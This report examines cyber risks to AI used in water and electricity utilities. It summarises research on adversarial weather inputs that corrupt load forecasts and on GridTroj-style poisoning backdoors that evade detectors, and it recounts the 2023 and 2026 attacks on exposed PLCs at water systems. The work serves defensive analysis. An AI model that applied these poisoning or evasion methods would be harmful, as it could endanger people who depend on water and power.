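# Cyber risks to AI systems in water and electricity utilities

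## How water and electricity utilities use AI

Water and electricity utilities use AI to forecast demand, schedule pumps and generators, monitor water quality and grid stability, and identify equipment that needs repair. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and control a utility's physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and treatment plants for water, or generators, lines, transformers and breakers for electricity. It is distinct from the office IT that handles email and billing. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past data instead of following rules an engineer wrote, has been used in OT for many years. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, arrived more recently.

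All of these models depend on data, so an attacker who can falsify the data can make the output wrong. A wrong output could hurt people if it is a command to a chlorine pump or a breaker, but a bad forecast does no harm if an engineer reads and discards it. Much of the disagreement about the risk is over what lies between the model and the equipment, such as an engineer's review.

### From a sensor to an action

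In a water storage tank above a town, for example, a pressure sensor at the bottom produces an electrical signal that rises with the depth of the water. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or breakers by fixed rules, converts the signal into a number and compares it with two limits. It starts the pump when the level falls below the lower limit and stops the pump when the level rises above the upper one. This loop involves no learning and can run without help from higher-level computers.

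The PLC also sends the reading to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects readings from many sites and lets operators send commands. SCADA shows the reading on the operator display, also called a human-machine interface (HMI), where staff monitor and control the process. A database called a historian stores a time-stamped copy, and many models use that copy rather than the live signal.

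Before a reading reaches a model, software cleans the data by discarding impossible values, filling gaps and aligning sources that report at different rates. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), gives examples of these rates for the grid. Fast sensors called phasor measurement units report 30 times a second, SCADA once every four seconds and weather feeds every five minutes. Cleaning also takes local knowledge, since a zero in a SCADA field may only mean that the sensor is offline.

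The model then produces an output, such as a 24-hour pumping plan for the tank. In advisory use, the plan appears on a screen and a person decides whether to act on it. In closed-loop use, software sends the plan through SCADA as a new limit or a start command, and the PLC carries it out without human approval. The response speed needed often determines which is used. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a battery that should respond within one second but whose data take five seconds to make the trip. Engineers then have to shorten the path or simplify the model, and a person could not approve each action within one second.

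The effect of a false value depends on where it enters this route. A false level at the sensor reaches the PLC, the operator and the model, while one in the historian reaches only the software that reads the historian. In the second case, the PLC keeps switching the pump by the true reading, at least until a closed-loop model sends it new limits.

### Which AI sits at which level

Engineers describe this stack with the Purdue model, the standard way to layer industrial networks, from the physical process at the bottom to the business offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, places AI on these levels roughly as follows.

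| Purdue level | What it contains | AI at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data on which models train |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models in some newer controllers, for spotting anomalies, balancing load or holding a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operator displays | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
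| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians and site-wide monitoring | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT and company-wide analysis | Language models and AI agents (software that takes actions by itself) for business workflow; threat detection on combined OT and IT data |

Machine learning typically fits levels 0 to 3, and language models fit levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from OT. The table includes both established and potential uses, so it shows where models could be used but not how common they are.

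Language models have also started to move closer to SCADA data, though as an aid to the operator. *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), a slide set from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), presents an application that lets staff ask questions about grid alarms in plain English. This year's version also suggests basic actions. The language model explains the results, but EPRI keeps the operational data separate from it. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes a comparable alarm tool from a US national laboratory, with the AI running on the premises.

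### What the models are for

Utilities were forecasting demand long before they had machine learning. Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so grid operators use the forecast to decide how many power stations to run and how much operating reserve to hold. Operating reserve is spare generating capacity kept ready in case demand exceeds the forecast or a power station fails. If the forecast is too low, the operator can run short of generating capacity. Water utilities have more leeway because they store water in tanks, and they use the forecast to decide how full to keep them.

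ERCOT's review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a forecasting tool in use at the body that manages about 90% of the Texas electric load. ERCOT predicts how much charge will remain in the grid's batteries and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages seven models, and a separate neural network covers some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the effect of any one model's errors, but it would presumably do little against a false reading that all seven use.

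Utilities use the forecast to schedule pumps and generators. A pump schedule sets when to fill the tanks, ideally while electricity is cheap, and how much water to keep in reserve for pressure and fire-fighting. Generator scheduling starts with unit commitment, the choice of which stations to start and when. Dispatch software then sets each station's output. For these tasks, AI is still mostly a proposed way to speed up conventional optimisation. EPRI ran a competition from November 2025 to March 2026 in which entrants' models attempted unit commitment with data from the Irish power system. Stewart and colleagues describe neural networks that approximate slower power-flow calculations, and hybrid designs in which a physics-based check verifies each proposed action.

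Dispatch software sometimes runs on faulty data. ERCOT traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous inputs, and found that some problems could stay undetected for more than six months. Its existing checks use fixed rules, and it is developing a machine-learning tool to find such errors faster. These errors were not attacks, but they suggest that bad data can remain in an important system for a long time.

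Water-quality monitoring relies on an anomaly detector, software that learns normal operation and raises an alarm when readings such as chlorine, acidity and cloudiness depart from it. An alarm may lead staff to take a sample, change a chemical dose or shut off part of the network. When the detector misses a problem, bad water gets through, and frequent false alarms wear out the staff who answer them.

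Grid-stability assessment determines whether the grid would survive the sudden loss of a line or a power station. It usually starts from state estimation, which computes the most likely condition of the whole grid from many imperfect measurements. Simulating every possible loss from that estimate takes a great deal of computing, so researchers train models to label a state secure or insecure almost instantly. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a toolbox of this kind from the European iTesla project and another that researchers validated on the Entergy system in New Orleans. Operators can use the label to decide whether to shift generation before anything fails.

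Predictive maintenance uses temperature, vibration and past failures to estimate which machine will break down next. The estimates determine which machines crews service and which they leave alone. CISA gives the fictional example of a model that should predict a generator's failures 30 days ahead, and names premature replacement as the risk if the model is wrong. Stewart and colleagues also list missed maintenance as a risk. This seems more serious for staff, who would be working beside a failing machine they believe is sound.

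### How much of it acts without approval

Accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe mostly advisory uses of AI on the grid. ERCOT puts its battery and load forecasts on an internal web platform where staff analyse market issues. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that sifts outage reports for its operators. EPRI's planning assistant drafts a scope of work for an engineer to approve, then configures batches of grid simulations.

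Some utilities use closed-loop systems, although Stewart and colleagues write in a white paper that the industry still approaches fully autonomous optimisation cautiously. They give the example of Entergy Louisiana, which uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are near failure and has a system that reroutes power automatically. Their description also includes sending crews to replace the transformers, so it is hard to tell how much of the system runs on its own. They also mention wildfire monitoring in which a high-risk reading near a power line can trigger a shutdown of the line.

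Water utilities seem to be further behind. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals, reports that 2% of utilities use AI at scale. The sample is too small for the exact figure to mean much, but it fits the other evidence. Smart Water Magazine's *A new report maps mounting pressures facing US water utilities* describes AI-enabled controls as moving into deployment "but slowly", and the respondents rated their own expertise in data science and AI at 1.78 on a scale from zero to five.

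An older survey, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023), randomly sampled 49 large US utilities and found that 12 had used AI in some form. The uses were experimental, manual or partial. This 24% is not comparable with the 2% in the newer survey, because the older survey counted any use among large utilities and the newer one counted use at scale.

*Water utilities aren't just adopting AI*, by the vendor Xylem, cites a Bluefield Research count of 107 utility-led AI initiatives worldwide in 2025. That is not many for a global industry, and some may be small pilots. A 2026 survey by the engineering firm Black & Veatch gives some indication of what utilities want from digital tools in general. Among respondents with a digital strategy, 70% named asset monitoring and analysis as a top objective, compared with 42% for operations, maintenance and control.

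None of these figures separates advisory from closed-loop use, so they can't be used to work out the share of closed-loop AI in either sector. That share is probably small, but it would be easy to undercount because some AI comes inside equipment that utilities buy for other reasons, and a utility that owns such equipment might not think of itself as an AI user. For example, Stewart and colleagues report that the meter maker Itron is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid, with voltage optimisation among the possible uses.

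A model that only forecasts demand can also become part of a closed loop without anyone deliberately choosing this. If scheduling software automatically takes in the forecast and sends the resulting plan to the pumps, no person has approved the action.

### Three ways to corrupt a model

False data injection means replacing true measurements with false ones before they reach the software that uses them. For instance, if an attacker makes a full tank appear half empty, the scheduling software may keep the pumps running until the tank overflows. This kind of attack can target conventional software as well as learned models, because both depend on true readings.

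An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a learned model gives a wrong output. For example, small changes to a few voltage readings might turn a stability model's answer from "insecure" to "secure" while each reading still looks ordinary to an engineer. Adversarial inputs overlap with false data injection, which would often be how an attacker delivers the altered values on a grid. In an adversarial input, the attacker chooses those values to exploit the particular model. Zhang and colleagues note that this differs from fooling an image classifier, where human eyes are the main check. On the grid, the altered data must get past both the operator and any detectors the utility has installed.

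Data poisoning corrupts the data used to train or retrain a model, so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. An attacker who relabels overheating transformers as healthy in the maintenance records could cause a model to miss the next one that overheats. Zhang and colleagues formulate the problem as two nested optimisations. Training finds the model parameters that minimise error on the clean data plus the attacker's additions, and the attacker chooses the additions that maximise the resulting model's error on the test data.

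A poisoned model can remain faulty after the break-in ends, even when it receives accurate readings. A maintenance team can also introduce a fault unintentionally. Stewart and colleagues warn that the team's interventions can bias a model towards ignoring outliers.

An attacker can tamper with a PLC without going through an AI model, by rewriting its program or sending it commands through an operator display. This can happen even at a utility that has no AI. Attackers may also use AI as a tool to find software flaws or write convincing emails, and the target may be a pump controller that is decades old.

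### Four views of the risk

Some people think learned models give attackers a new way to cause physical harm. Others think ordinary controllers are the weaker point, and that an attacker who can reach them has little need to fool a model. A third view is that AI makes utilities safer on balance by catching failures and intrusions that staff would miss, so not using it also carries risk. A fourth is that AI should advise but be kept out of safety decisions.

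These views differ on questions of fact: whether false sensor readings pass the checks that utilities run, whether a wrong output reaches a pump, valve or breaker, and whether operators and maintenance crews would notice in time. They also differ on which assurance practices to require of utilities and what evidence would show that those practices work.

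## The case that AI models give attackers a new way to cause physical harm

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning models argue that a utility's forecasts may be easier to attack than its equipment. A demand forecast depends on weather data that usually comes from outside the utility. A small change to that data can cause a large forecasting error, and staff may later retrain the model on the false records. Operators use the forecast to help choose which power stations run the next day, so an attacker could leave a grid short of generation without gaining access to a breaker or controller.

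The experiments behind this view concern electricity, and the harm to people would be indirect. When generation falls short, operators disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which is called load shedding. Those customers can lose cooling in a heatwave, or power for medical equipment at home. The experiments measure lost supply, cost and voltage, so any estimate of injuries has to be based on those measurements.

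### False temperatures in a demand forecast

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) ran what they believed was the first security evaluation of load (electricity demand) forecasting. They trained three neural networks to forecast Swiss demand from past demand, weather forecasts and the calendar, using hourly data from January 2015 to May 2017. On clean test data the networks were off by 1.5% to 1.7% on average.

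The attacker in this experiment knew what type of neural network the operator used, but not its parameters or anything about the power stations. The attacker could change only the temperature data, which came from an online weather service, and not the load records or the model itself. Each temperature could change by only a few degrees, so that the day's temperature curve would still look normal.

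Within those limits, the attack is an optimisation problem. The attacker gives the forecasting model f false temperatures x̃ in place of the true temperatures x. To make the operator expect too little demand, the attacker looks for the x̃ that minimises f(x̃) while keeping |x̃ − x| below a limit ε in every hour. To make the operator expect too much, the attacker maximises f(x̃) under the same limit.

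Solving the problem takes some knowledge of how the forecast responds to each temperature. Chen, Tan and Zhang tried two ways of getting it without seeing inside the model. In the first, they trained a stand-in model on historical data and worked out the attack on that. In the second, they sent the real model slightly different inputs and compared the resulting forecasts, which an attacker could conceivably do where a company sells forecasts as an online service. With temperature changes of at most 4 °F (2.2 °C), the average forecast errors were as follows.

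| Forecasting model | Clean data | Attack worked out on a stand-in | Attack worked out from queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with a longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Changing the temperature input by 1 °F moved the recurrent network's load forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, on a system whose load ranges from 6,500 to 9,500 MW. Changing it by 5 °F moved the forecast by more than 1,200 MW. A laptop computed the false temperatures in under a second, so the attacker needed no special equipment.

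The stand-in results probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because Chen, Tan and Zhang trained the stand-in on the same data as the real model. They say a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack. The query results don't have this problem, and they came close to those of an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

### From a wrong forecast to lost supply

A forecast error matters only if it changes what the generators do. Chen, Tan and Zhang fed the false forecasts into a simulated grid with seven generators and a total capacity of 11,900 MW. Software used the forecast to choose which generators would run the next day, with an operating reserve of 3%. The next day, it dispatched only those generators to meet the real load. If they could not meet that load, the simulation shed some of it.

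Raising the forecast mostly wasted money. Small temperature changes added some start-up costs. Larger ones sometimes produced a quite different schedule, and on some days the extra cost reached four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000.

Pushing the forecast down did more harm than pushing it up. Over ten weeks of test data, with temperatures altered by up to 4 °F, the grid shed load on 27% of days under the stand-in attack and 31% under the query attack. On 86% to 90% of days, the scheduled stations could not raise their output as fast as demand rose. In one example, the false forecast led the software to leave a 1,500 MW generator off, and midday demand then exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 MW.

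These rates are likely too high for a real grid. A 3% reserve on this system is only about 200 to 285 MW. Operators normally hold at least enough to replace their largest unit, which here would be 1,500 MW or more. A reserve that size would have absorbed a 1,000 MW error, though it would have left little to cover a breakdown. However, the simulation left out the limits of power lines, and Chen, Tan and Zhang expected worse effects in a more constrained system.

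A companion study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), included the power lines that the earlier study left out. It used two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 nodes, and scaled Swiss demand data to them. Each node had its own demand forecast, and the attacker could corrupt only some of these. An attacker who knew the grid's layout looked for lines and generators already close to their limits and corrupted the forecasts nearby. An attacker who did not know the layout picked nodes at random.

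With clean forecasts, the 14-node grid never shed load. When an attacker who knew its layout changed temperatures by 5 °F, the grid shed load on more than 100 of 122 test days. Corrupting the forecast for a single node was enough on more than 40 days. Choosing nodes at random also caused load shedding, but the attacker had to corrupt more forecasts for the same effect. For the 118-node grid, the evidence is one example day, on which the false schedule switched off several generators, overloaded lines and led to load shedding. This shows that the effect is possible on a larger grid, but not how often it would happen.

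Both test grids had more than 1.5 times the capacity they needed at the yearly peak, so the shortage arose because too few power stations were switched on and able to deliver power where people needed it. The simulation had no way to start another station during the day. How much of the simulated damage would also occur on a real grid depends heavily on that restriction.

### A worked example

Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand of 40,000 MW on a hot day, and each extra degree Celsius raises demand by 1.5%, or 600 MW, as air conditioners work harder. (These numbers are illustrative.) If the weather feed reads 2 °C too low, the forecast will be 1,200 MW too low. The operator has 1,500 MW in reserve, which is enough to cover the difference without customers noticing and leaves 300 MW.

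Then a 1,000 MW power station fails. With a true forecast, the reserve would have covered the loss with 500 MW to spare, but with the false one, the grid is 700 MW short and the operator may have to disconnect customers. The shortage results from both the station's failure and the false feed, which used up the margin that the operator was keeping for a breakdown.

The balance in each case is the reserve plus any plants that can start in time, minus the hidden demand and the lost station's output. Hourly forecast updates reduce the hidden demand, because an attacker who controls only the weather feed cannot change the meters. By mid-morning the measured load exceeds the forecast, and an update that uses the latest readings corrects some of the error. If updates correct half of it early enough to bring more stations on, the grid is 100 MW short. If the operator also has 500 MW of fast-starting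 plants outside the reserve, such as gas turbines, there is no shortage.

| Case | Hidden demand (MW) | Lost station (MW) | Reserve (MW) | Fast-starting plants (MW) | Balance (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False feed only | 1,200 | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | +300 |
| False feed, then a station fails | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | −700 |
| The same, with hourly updates | 600 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | −100 |
| The same, with updates and fast-starting plants | 600 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 | +400 |

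The gap would remain on a grid whose idle plants are mostly large steam units, which can take many hours to start. It would also remain if the fast-starting plants had no fuel or were already running.

The example assumes an ordinary wrong reading, which moves the forecast only as much as a real change in the weather would. In the Swiss experiments, a change of 2.2 °C produced errors of 9% to 13%, whereas the 1.5% rule would give about 3%. Swiss demand may respond to temperature differently, but much of the error probably came from the networks overreacting to an unusual pattern of temperatures. An adversarial input exploits that overreaction. On the 40,000 MW grid, a 10% error would hide 4,000 MW of demand, far more than the reserve. It would also be much easier to spot, because demand would run thousands of megawatts above the forecast from early in the day.

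### Corrupting the weather forecast itself

A utility could defend itself by comparing temperatures from two weather services. More recent work suggests that this may not be enough, because an attacker might corrupt the observations that the services use to make their forecasts.

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked the kind of AI model behind Google's GenCast weather forecasts. They altered less than 0.1% of the measurements, roughly what an attacker could alter by tampering with data from one of the nearly one hundred satellites used in modern forecasting. The changes were statistically indistinguishable from natural noise, yet they produced false forecasts of hurricanes, heatwaves and heavy rain. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, similarly steered AI weather forecasts towards chosen outcomes by slightly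 changing the starting conditions.

If this worked in practice, a utility would receive an authentic feed from its usual supplier with the wrong temperatures in it, and encrypting the feed would not help. Two suppliers that rely on the same observations might both be wrong, although an attack tuned to one weather model might not work on another. Both studies are about the weather forecast, so any effect on a power station is inferred from the Swiss results. An attacker would also need access to a meteorological data source, and a false heatwave would draw the attention of everyone else who uses the forecast.

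### Restoration after a blackout

A grid recovering from a blackout has much less spare capacity than one in normal operation. Crews restore it in stages, often as microgrids, which are separate sections that run on local batteries and solar power. At each stage the operator reconnects only as many customers as the local sources can supply, so the plan depends on a forecast of how much power those customers will draw. Reconnected customers draw more than usual for a while because heaters, fridges and air conditioners all start at once. In one common model, homes reconnected in the morning draw more than twice their normal load at first, and the excess takes minutes to fade.

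*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) tested what false weather data would do to such a plan. Each forecast used 72 hours of data. The "sparse" attack ranked the weather values by how strongly each one affected the forecast and altered only the top few. Changing ten values raised the forecast error 2.4 times as much as a standard attack did on one type of neural network, and 3.4 times as much on another. Each further change added less error as the number of altered values rose to 100, which suggests that the forecasts are vulnerable mainly through a few hours of weather data.

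Chao and colleagues then made restoration plans from the corrupted forecasts for a modified version of a standard 123-node test network, and used a three-phase power-flow calculation to check the plans against the true loads. Local networks carry power on three separate conductors, or phases, and customers do not load them equally. A plan can balance supply and demand in total and still fail on one phase, so the calculation balances them on each phase at every node. It also enforces limits on voltage, line flows and how fast the sources can change their output.

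Three of the four microgrids failed the check at some stage.

| Microgrid | Altered values needed | Stage that failed | Share of demand left unrestored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81% |

Local sources could not raise their output quickly enough, which broke the limits on power balance but not those on voltage. Most of the sources were inverters that deliver a fixed output. Only a few could adjust to cover the difference between the planned and real load, and a cap limited how much their output could change from one stage to the next. In microgrid 4, the plan allowed for 2,822 kW but the real load was 2,844 kW, and the adjustable sources could not cover the extra 22 kW. A similar error of 21 kW in the first stage had done no harm because the cap did not yet apply.

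The result shows that an error too small to matter on an ordinary day could delay the restoration of power, and a longer blackout endangers people who depend on powered equipment. But 22 kW is less than 1% of the load. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecast was accurate apart from the attack, whereas forecasts for a few streets are rarely that good. A plan with so little slack would probably fail often even without an attacker, and a crew that found itself 22 kW short could reconnect fewer customers and try again. Chao and colleagues suggest letting the fixed-output sources carry more of the load early on so that the adjustable ones keep room to respond, which would help whether the error came from an attack or from ordinary forecasting.

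### Poisoned training data

The attacks described so far change the inputs to a finished model. An attacker could also tamper with the data used to retrain it. Utilities retrain their forecasting models on new data as demand changes and as customers add solar panels and electric cars.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, used this opening to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input. Their method, GridTroj, adds the pattern to some of the training examples and replaces the outcome that followed with a false one. The trained model forecasts normally until the pattern appears in its input, then produces the forecast the attacker wants. Earlier backdoors for forecasting models were designed only to reproduce a chosen false forecast. GridTroj also picks the hours and the type of error that would most disrupt the grid's schedule.

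The tests covered three tasks on four standard local networks. In a scheduling task with batteries and time-varying prices, operating costs averaged 18.5% above the lowest possible when the backdoor was active, compared with 1.3% for a clean model. In a voltage-control task, voltages strayed more than 5% from their normal level 0.80% of the time, compared with 0.12% for a clean model, which is a more than sixfold rise from a very low base.

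On one simulated day, the backdoored model forecast too much solar power, so the battery stored too little energy for the evening. The network then bought power at peak prices, and many electric cars had their charging cut or interrupted. The settings of the voltage-control equipment did not change. If a utility can limit car charging at any moment, the attack costs money and annoys drivers. If it cannot, the cars overload the network, and in that case the scheduling software found no workable solution. Chen, Xie and colleagues do not say which case is more common.

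Perhaps the most worrying result is that GridTroj was hard to detect. The backdoored model was almost as accurate on clean data as a model without the backdoor, so it would probably pass a routine accuracy test. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data scored about 0.50 at spotting the poisoned data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.78 and 0.82 against an older poisoning method. Simple physical checks did not help much either. Some of the older attacks produced data that showed solar power at night, but GridTroj produced almost no such errors.

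This attack requires a lot of access. The attacker does not need to know the model's design, but must be able to observe the inputs and outputs of both the forecast and the scheduling software, insert false records into the training data, and later place the pattern in the live data. Someone with that much access inside a utility might have simpler ways to cause physical harm.

Poisoning also works on much older forecasting methods. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates an attack on demand forecasts from ordinary linear regression, which utilities used long before neural networks. The attack lowers the historical load figures, so the model predicts too little demand and the grid risks a blackout. Raising the figures leads to wasted generation instead. Part of the risk that researchers attribute to AI therefore comes from relying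 on past data, whatever the method, although the hidden trigger does need a more flexible model.

### Learned controllers and stability models

A learned controller affects equipment more directly than a forecast does, and grid operators are interested in such controllers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the French transmission operator RTE aims to use machine learning to run its network safely and autonomously.

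Most of these controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones earn the best score. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) studies a controller for a 123-node local network with 20 solar systems, batteries and voltage-control equipment. An adversarial input here is slightly false data about the network that could lead the controller to choose the wrong setting. The paper proposes adversarial training as a defence, which mixes such inputs into the training so that the controller learns to cope with them. It trains one version normally and two against different attacks, then tests each hardened version on both attacks. This is sensible because a defence tuned to one attack may fail against another.

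Controllers that switch lines to relieve overloads also seem to have trouble. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that includes its own experiments on a 14-node grid, found that learned controllers struggle in adversarial settings. The adversary in such tests usually cuts power lines rather than tampering with data, so this is evidence of fragility under stress more than of weakness to false data. The survey also calls the gap between its test grids and real ones a significant challenge, which limits both the conclusions that can be drawn about attacks on these controllers and the case for using them to run a grid.

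A wrong answer from a stability model could lead an operator to leave the grid in a dangerous state, even though the model does not control equipment itself. *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025) cites earlier work in which adversarial inputs led to severe failures of such models. *QSTAformer* (2025) sets out test conditions for models that predict whether voltage will recover in the seconds after a disturbance. In these tests, the attacker alters readings from fast grid sensors called phasor measurement units by 1%, 3% or 5% of normal voltage. The attacker has full knowledge of the model in one scenario and partial knowledge in another, more realistic one.

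*QSTAformer* describes all three sizes of change as within the normal error of these sensors, but the usual accuracy limit for phasor measurement units in steady conditions is 1%. A 5% change would be a faulty reading by most standards, and other checks might catch it. The 1% tests deserve the most weight, because an engineer would have little reason to doubt a reading changed by that amount.

### How much access the attacker needs

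Critics can fairly object that all of these results come from simulations that favor the attacker. Some of the simulated attackers have the utility's own training data, a map of the grid or unlimited time to query the model. The simulated utilities have small reserves and no staff who might question a strange forecast.

Another weakness in the case is that utilities might detect the attacks. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) examines forecasts of electricity prices, which factories use to decide when to run their machines. Stronger attacks caused larger errors but also distorted the data more visibly. The study concluded that an attack could go unnoticed only up to a strength of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is an extreme attack. If the same holds for demand forecasts, some of the largest published errors come from attacks that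 a utility would catch. Chen, Tan and Zhang limited the size of their temperature changes, but their evidence that operators would miss them was mainly that the curves with and without the changes looked alike.

The researchers have a reasonable reply to doubts about access. Chen, Tan and Zhang assumed an attacker with less access and knowledge than earlier studies did. Studies of attacks on state estimation, for example, had often assumed full knowledge of the grid and the power to rewrite its meter readings. Chao and colleagues add that weather data often travels without strong authentication, and that utilities increasingly run forecasts on cloud platforms, where an attacker could query a model without entering the utility's own network. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* also mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major US load-forecasting provider.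 The attack makes access more plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone has used such a company to falsify a forecast.

Researchers rely on simulation because nobody can responsibly run these attacks on a live grid. Partly for this reason, Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues (2020) built the testbed described in *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability*. It connects software for designing neural networks to a simulator of local grids, so researchers can attack a forecast and follow the effects. A utility could run similar tests with its own model, reserve rules and usual forecast updates, which would be far more informative than another attack on a standard test grid.

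The reply is weaker on what happens after the forecast goes wrong. The Swiss simulations don't include operators starting another power station or asking a neighbouring grid for help when demand exceeds the forecast. A water utility would have even more time to react because it stores water in tanks, and its pumps have their own protective devices. The researchers have made a good case that an outsider could corrupt a forecast, but they have less evidence that the error would last long enough to cut anyone's supply.

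## The case that ordinary controllers are the weaker point

Many people who investigate break-ins at utilities regard attacks on AI models as needless effort. Someone who wants to stop a town's pump can look for a PLC exposed to the public internet, log in with the default password, and stop the pump. The GridTroj backdoor requires far more access, and even a false weather feed harms customers only if the operating reserve runs out before anyone corrects the forecast.

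Attackers in 2026 mostly behaved as this view predicts. Ryan Pearson of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told NPR that disrupting industrial equipment at scale "now depends on exposure, not skill" (*Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds*, 2026). Strangers can reach an exposed controller over the internet, and it often has a weak password or none.

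### The 2023 attacks on Unitronics controllers

In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began breaking into PLCs made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a joint government advisory, links the group to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The devices were open to the internet and still had their default passwords. The attackers left a message on the screens declaring all Israeli-made equipment a target.

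At Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh, the intruders reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line. Sophos, in *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*, judged the wider campaign global and probably opportunistic, which would mean Aliquippa was hit because of the brand of controller it owned and how that controller was connected.

The group compromised at least 75 devices in the United States. On some, it went beyond vandalism and replaced the control program with its own code. US agencies were still finding that code in 2026.

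### The 2026 campaign against US water systems

On 7 April 2026 the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies published advisory AA26-097A, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. Since at least March, intruders had been disrupting programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at water utilities, energy companies and local governments. They tampered with project files, which hold a PLC's control program and settings, and falsified data on operator displays. A few victims had their operations interrupted and lost money. The agencies attributed the campaign to an Iranian-affiliated group and thought it had escalated because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

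The agencies updated the advisory on 22 July to cover PLCs from at least three manufacturers instead of one. They also reported that the intruders had disabled the shutdown and alarm functions on some controllers.

On 26 and 27 July, attackers disrupted water systems in more than 30 Minnesota communities. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, an operator found on Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump was not working, as McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* The city took the plant off the internet, and its two-person public works department ran it by hand.

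On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a public notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The attackers had changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer connect to them. This caused loss of view, meaning operators could no longer see the true state of the process. Some utilities also lost control of equipment.

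The effects included flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because it can let untreated ground water seep into water mains through cracks and joints. Some utilities told residents to boil their water, according to WaterISAC, the water sector's security network (*CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT*, 2026).

According to the same alert, the victims included utilities with mature security programmes, so neglect by small towns cannot be the whole explanation. The FBI and EPA pointed to contractors who had set up similar networks for several customers, which let an attacker exploit the same weakness repeatedly. They also found that the damage depended on whether a PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

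CISA said in August that the campaign had involved malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems during July, most commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. The attacks reached at least 12 states but caused no significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with flooding and boil-water notices unless "significant" refers to the sector as a whole.

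The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, according to the EPA count cited in Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026). Even if each of CISA's 100 systems belonged to a different utility, the attackers would have targeted only about 0.2% of them. They had many other potential targets. CyberScoop's *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers* reported that a scan in August found about 4,400 exposed controllers of brands that water systems use, including 22 in cities that had just suffered attacks.

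Two later investigations suggest the activity was older and wider than it first appeared. On 30 November Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of the group CyberAv3ngers. ThreatRoundup summarised the study in *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). Unit 42 found that the group had spent 18 months building servers equipped with ordinary engineering software for several brands of PLC. The group had moved from defacing screens to rewriting control programs and faking the values operators see. Siemens, which helped with the research, found no unknown flaws in its products, and the attackers needed only exposed and poorly configured controllers.

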